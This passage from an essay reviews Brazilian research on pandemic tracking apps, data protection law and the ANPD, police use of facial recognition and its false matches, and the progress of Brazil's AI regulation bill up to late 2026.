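| Dados do Bem (Rio de Janeiro) | Assessed symptoms, selected people for tests and mapped infections | Went to central systems, with some sharing with government |
| Inloco (a company in Recife) | Estimated how many people were staying at home | Went to a cloud service, with grouped data shared with authorities |

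Dycovid needed no registration, while Monitora Covid-19 asked for a taxpayer number, full address and mother's name. The privacy policy of Dados do Bem allowed data collection for "public security", which had little to do with testing. This worried Ramiro and Canto because the app combined health information with records of where people went.

Inloco's main business was advertising. Its location software ran inside more than 600 other apps on over 60 million phones. For the pandemic, the company collected the same kinds of data under a new list of purposes. In April 2020 its policy allowed it to share a person's location history with public bodies if the person consented, but that passage was gone by July.

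The apps may also not have helped much. Only 60 percent of Brazilian adults had a smartphone in 2019. Dycovid relied on GPS, which can register people on different floors of a building as close contacts. Users of Dados do Bem complained that the app told them to get tested but then offered no appointment.

Ramiro and Canto worked mainly from privacy policies, technical descriptions and user reviews. These sources show what the operators allowed themselves to do and where some users had trouble, but not whether anyone misused the data. None of the four tools had open source code, so outsiders could not check whether the software worked as promised. Singapore and India published the code of their tracing apps; India did so after pressure from privacy and security groups.

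## What does the work say about data protection, facial recognition and AI regulation?

### Public bodies under the LGPD

Reia and Cruz criticized city plans that ignored privacy but also doubted that the federal government would follow its own data protection law, the LGPD. They explained why in their 2021 chapter of Reia and Belli's book, which they finished when the law had been in force for less than a year and Jair Bolsonaro was president.

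The LGPD has a separate chapter on public bodies. A city or ministry may process personal data only for a public purpose within its legal powers, and it must tell people what it does with the data and on what legal basis. It often doesn't need their consent, because carrying out a public policy can be a sufficient legal basis. The law's general principles still apply. The ANPD can ask a public body to publish an impact report but can't fine it.

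President Michel Temer vetoed four provisions on how public authorities share data with one another, largely on the grounds that such sharing is routine and essential to government. That is a good argument for allowing the sharing, but it doesn't justify having fewer rules for it.

There is a bigger gap in policing, where a mistake can put someone in jail. The LGPD exempts public security, national defense and criminal investigation, and leaves them to a separate law, which Congress had not passed when the book came out. In their chapter on video surveillance, Lobato, Francisco and Hurel think that the LGPD's principles bind the police anyway, but principles are harder to enforce than detailed rules.

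### Three warnings and what happened next

Reia and Cruz's first warning was about the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority. Vetoes by Temer and Bolsonaro had weakened its design, and the law placed it under the Presidency for its first two years. Bolsonaro then named military officers to three of its five director posts and gave them the longest terms. According to research that Reia and Cruz cite, only China and Russia were known to have military personnel in comparable authorities. The directors would also draw up the shortlists from which the president chose civil society and business members of the advisory council, so the government in effect screened its own critics at both stages.

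The structural problem has since eased. In 2022 the ANPD became a separate public body with administrative autonomy, and in September 2025 the government made it a regulatory agency, with new duties to protect children online. The president still nominates the directors, subject to Senate approval, so the authority's independence depends partly on who holds office.

The second warning was about Decree 10,046 of October 2019, which created a central citizen database, the Cadastro Base do Cidadão. The database was meant to link records that agencies held separately, including taxpayer numbers, employment records, fingerprints and the way a person walks. Bolsonaro issued the decree without consulting civil society. Reia and Cruz feared that an authoritarian government could use the database to monitor its opponents, and noted that the intelligence agency and the army had asked for access.

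In September 2022 the Supreme Court allowed the database to continue but restricted it. Agencies may share data only for a legitimate and specific purpose, and only as much as that purpose requires. They must also follow the LGPD and publicize what they do. The court ordered the government to change the committee in charge, which had consisted only of federal officials. The judges accepted much of the criticism but rejected the idea that a central database was unlawful in itself.

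Third, Reia and Cruz objected to the part of a proposed constitutional amendment that would reserve legislation on data protection to the federal level, though they welcomed the part that would make data protection a fundamental right. They described a disagreement among privacy experts. Supporters of a single national law feared a patchwork of local rules in which technology companies would settle in the cities with the weakest ones. Opponents pointed out that cities handle personal data every day and were already facing problems with ride-hailing apps and facial recognition that might need local rules.

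Congress adopted both parts in February 2022. There is a case for this decision, since few municipalities have the staff to write a good data protection law. Cities can still regulate how their own departments apply the LGPD, and some have set up councils for this. But a city that wants to go further, for example by banning a technology, may now face the objection that only Congress can legislate on the matter.

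### Rio, Lyon and Barcelona

In another chapter of Reia and Belli's book, Luca Belli and Danilo Doneda consider what a city could do within these limits. Their Brazilian case is a 2013 agreement between Rio de Janeiro and Waze, the navigation app that Google bought that year. Waze gave the city's operations center live data on traffic jams and accidents, and the city gave Waze its own traffic data and notice of road closures. Waze then turned the arrangement into a global program, which had 600 partners in 50 countries by August 2018.

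The data from Waze was supposed to be aggregated, so in theory the city received nothing about identifiable drivers. Belli and Doneda were more worried about the lack of rules. Rio had no law specifying which data the city could exchange with a company or how either side could use it. A 2018 decree required ride-hailing companies to hand over data, some of it personal, for traffic planning and supervision, but it set few limits on what officials could do with it. Rio had legislated on personal data early, though, with a 1986 municipal law that let residents see and correct the records the city held on them.

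Belli and Doneda also note that the LGPD may not address the harm a city can cause by sorting residents into groups and predicting how each group will behave. The law protects information about an identified or identifiable person, but this practice can harm people in a group even if no record names them. Belli and Doneda recommend impact reports and extra caution, and in some cases a ban.

Their good examples are European. In Lyon, a pilot called MesInfos gave 2,700 people personal cloud storage, where companies and public bodies placed copies of the data they held, such as energy use. Participants could then try new services that used this data for their benefit. Barcelona, under Mayor Ada Colau, opened up its technology purchasing, preferred free software, and created Decidim, a platform where residents can make proposals and take part in city decisions. The city also published a guide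 that turns these aims into procedures for officials.

I would be cautious about importing either model, because MesInfos was small and Barcelona already had 500 kilometers of fiber-optic cable and years of experience with such projects. The chapter also relies heavily on plans and stated principles, and Belli and Doneda acknowledge that the test is whether the city carries them out. Still, a Brazilian city could publish its agreement with a company like Waze without having Barcelona's budget.

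### Cameras in three cities

Lobato, Francisco and Hurel spent almost ten months studying surveillance in Rio, Salvador and Campinas, all early users of Huawei's software. They interviewed officials and experts, and filed freedom of information requests. Their figures cover facial recognition up to late 2019:

| City | Use | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| Rio de Janeiro | Pilot in Copacabana, around the Maracanã stadium and near Santos Dumont airport | 63 arrests, 2 missing people found |
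| Salvador | About 300 cameras, in places such as stations, the airport and a stadium | 80 arrests, 1 missing person found |
| Campinas | Tests with photos of volunteers from the city's staff | No arrests |

The public-security case rests mainly on these results. Police can't remember thousands of faces, and a camera that finds a fugitive at a station may save weeks of searching. Officials also value recordings as evidence and argue that cameras help them make better use of scarce officers. License-plate readers, which raise fewer identity problems, helped Campinas recover or seize about 354 vehicles between 2015 and 2018.

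But arrest totals don't show whether crime fell or how many innocent people the police stopped. Low-resolution cameras, bad light and rain limit what the software can recognize, and money limits where cities put it. Lobato and colleagues call the result "selective vision". Rio placed its pilot in Copacabana, a tourist district that is not among the city's most violent. Poorer and more violent neighborhoods rarely got cameras that could help with crime. The police who ran the systems knew about the technical faults but, in the researchers' view, didn't see how the cameras could reinforce old patterns of suspicion against Black and poor people.

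The law did little to check surveillance. The researchers found 59 state and municipal laws on closed-circuit cameras, mostly about where to put the cameras. Four states had laws on facial recognition, and only Rio's mentioned individual rights and penalties for violating them.

### How false matches happen

Facial recognition software turns the face in a camera image into a list of numbers and scores its similarity to lists made from photos of wanted people. If a score passes a threshold, the system sends an alert. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but misses more wanted people, so no setting removes both errors.

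Even a low error rate can produce mostly false alerts, because nearly everyone who walks past a camera is innocent. Suppose that 100,000 people pass through a station and 20 of them have warrants against them. The software spots 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. That makes about 100 false alerts and 18 correct ones, so only 15 percent of the alerts are right, although the software handled 99.9 percent of the innocent people correctly. (The numbers are invented, but the problem is general.)

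Facial recognition software tends to make more errors on faces that are rare in the photos it learned from. When the US standards institute NIST tested 189 algorithms in 2019, it found that many produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for some demographic groups as for others. Reia and Cruz cite Brazilian research on the misidentification of Black and transgender people, and add that a mistaken alert is more dangerous for people whom the police already treat violently.

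Bad records cause errors too. In July 2019 police in Copacabana took a woman to the station after the system matched her with a fugitive who was already in prison. In April 2024 police in Aracaju removed a young Black man from a football stadium because of a false match, and the state of Sergipe suspended its system.

Better software would help with such cases, but it wouldn't make the burden equal. A network of Brazilian security researchers counted 151 arrests through facial recognition in four states in 2019. It had information on race for only 42 of the people arrested, about 90 percent of whom were Black. This figure partly reflects who already had a warrant, so it doesn't show that the matches were wrong. But it suggests that even a system that worked perfectly would carry the existing inequalities of Brazilian policing into stations and stadiums.

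Facial recognition has nevertheless spread quickly. In 2025 Brazil's federal public defenders and the research center CESeC counted 376 active projects, which could cover about 83 million people. São Paulo credits its Smart Sampa network with the arrest of more than a thousand fugitives. Arrests are politically attractive and easy to count, while false alerts are much harder for outsiders to find.

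### Lawsuits, a fine and attempts at a ban

In their 2023 article, Reia and Cruz describe how Brazilian organizations resisted surveillance. The consumer institute Idec was central to several cases. It sued ViaQuatro, which runs line 4 of the São Paulo metro, for filming passengers as they looked at advertisements, and the court ruled against the company. In a second case, Idec, public defenders and other groups challenged a plan for facial recognition on lines 1, 2 and 3. The court suspended the system because it could affect passengers' fundamental rights, but this was an interim order that did not settle whether the technology was legal.

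Idec also complained about Hering, a clothing chain that had used facial recognition on customers without their knowledge. The national consumer secretariat fined the company. Consumer law gives people fairly clear grounds to complain about commercial uses like those in the ViaQuatro and Hering cases, but it is harder to win a case against a police force that says it is looking for murderers.

In 2021, a city councilor and a state deputy in Rio introduced the first bills to ban facial recognition in public places. In June 2022, more than 50 legislators across Brazil presented similar bills. They argued that facial recognition makes everyone a suspect and restricts freedom of movement. All of them came from three left-wing parties, PSOL, PT and PCdoB, which are weak in many state and city legislatures.

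Reia and Cruz support this movement but acknowledge that lawsuits are slow, expensive and risky, and that the campaigns can't yet match the "avalanche" of new systems. They make a good case for public defenders and civil society groups working together, since the defenders have legal standing and staff and the groups have technical knowledge. They cite a court in Buenos Aires that suspended the city's system after finding that the security ministry had illegally used the biometric data of 7.5 million people whom nobody was looking for. The ruling's finding is a stronger argument for a ban than any error rate, because it concerns what officials do with a system that works.

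### From Article 20 to the AI bill

Brazil already has one general rule on automated decisions, Article 20 of the LGPD. It lets people ask for a review of a decision that affects their interests and was based solely on automated processing of their personal data, including decisions that profile them as workers, consumers or borrowers. They can also ask for the criteria behind the decision. If a company invokes trade secrecy, the ANPD can audit the system for discrimination.

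The article has two weaknesses. It doesn't require a human to carry out the review, because Bolsonaro vetoed that requirement in 2019 and Congress let the veto stand. It also covers only decisions made "solely" by a machine, so if an officer glances at an alert before stopping someone, the police can say that a human decided. They could make that argument even if public security weren't exempt.

The version of Bill 2338 of 2023 that the Senate approved in December 2024 would go further. It sorts AI systems by risk and would ban some uses, such as social scoring by the state and predicting from people's personality traits that they will commit a crime. High-risk uses, including many systems for hiring, school admissions and public benefits, would stay legal but require safeguards such as an impact assessment. Anyone affected by an AI system would have a right to know about it and to be treated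 fairly. If the system is high-risk, they could also demand an explanation, challenge the result and ask for human review. The ANPD would coordinate enforcement with other regulators, and fines could reach 50 million reais per violation.

The Senate's text also bans live biometric identification in public places, with exceptions for:

- criminal investigations, with a judge's permission and under further conditions
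- searches for victims and missing people, and serious threats to life
- people caught in the act of more serious crimes
- the recapture of fugitives and the enforcement of arrest warrants.

The last exception seems to me to allow most of what the ban prohibits. Police in Salvador and São Paulo use facial recognition mainly to find people with warrants, which requires scanning everyone else too. The bill would add some conditions, but a city could probably keep its network running.

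Digital rights groups therefore want a stricter ban, although they broadly support the bill's rights for affected people. Many companies object that its duties are costly and would hold back Brazilian developers. Musicians, writers and publishers have focused on a provision that would make developers pay for copyrighted works used in training. The sides differ from one dispute to the next, which helps explain the delay.

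In June 2026 the president of the Chamber of Deputies, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote on the AI bill because deputies were still drafting their text and wanted to talk to the Senate first (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). By July, Congress had postponed it until after the elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). On October 1 the Chamber was still discussing the bill, with 37 other proposals attached (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). The bill appears to have still been there in early December.

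Deputies are also advancing narrower bills. The Chamber's science and technology committee approved one on consumers' rights that includes human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). The same committee backed a change to the Marco Civil that would apply data protection rules to the data that AI systems use, according to Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial*. Another proposal deals with AI in the public sector. The consumer bill would restore much of what Article 20 lost in 2019, but committee approval does not make either bill law.

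### Reia's later work on AI

Reia and Cruz did the research for both of their smart-city studies before Bill 2338 existed, and neither study gives Reia's view of the bill. Their criticisms are still relevant to its subject, especially those about police cameras and about who gets a say before a city buys a system.

Reia returned to the subject of public participation at McGill. Reia and Ana Brandusescu edited *Artificial Intelligence in the City* (2022), a collection on civic engagement and public trust. Cruz contributed a chapter on where facial recognition was heading in Brazil. Reia and Cruz later drew on that chapter to argue that Brazilian groups had made more progress through courts and government agencies than through legislatures, the opposite of the pattern in Europe and the United States.

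In 2025 Reia wrote about Brazil again, in an article on smart infrastructure and techno-authoritarianism. The concern goes back to the 2021 chapter's warning about the citizen database.
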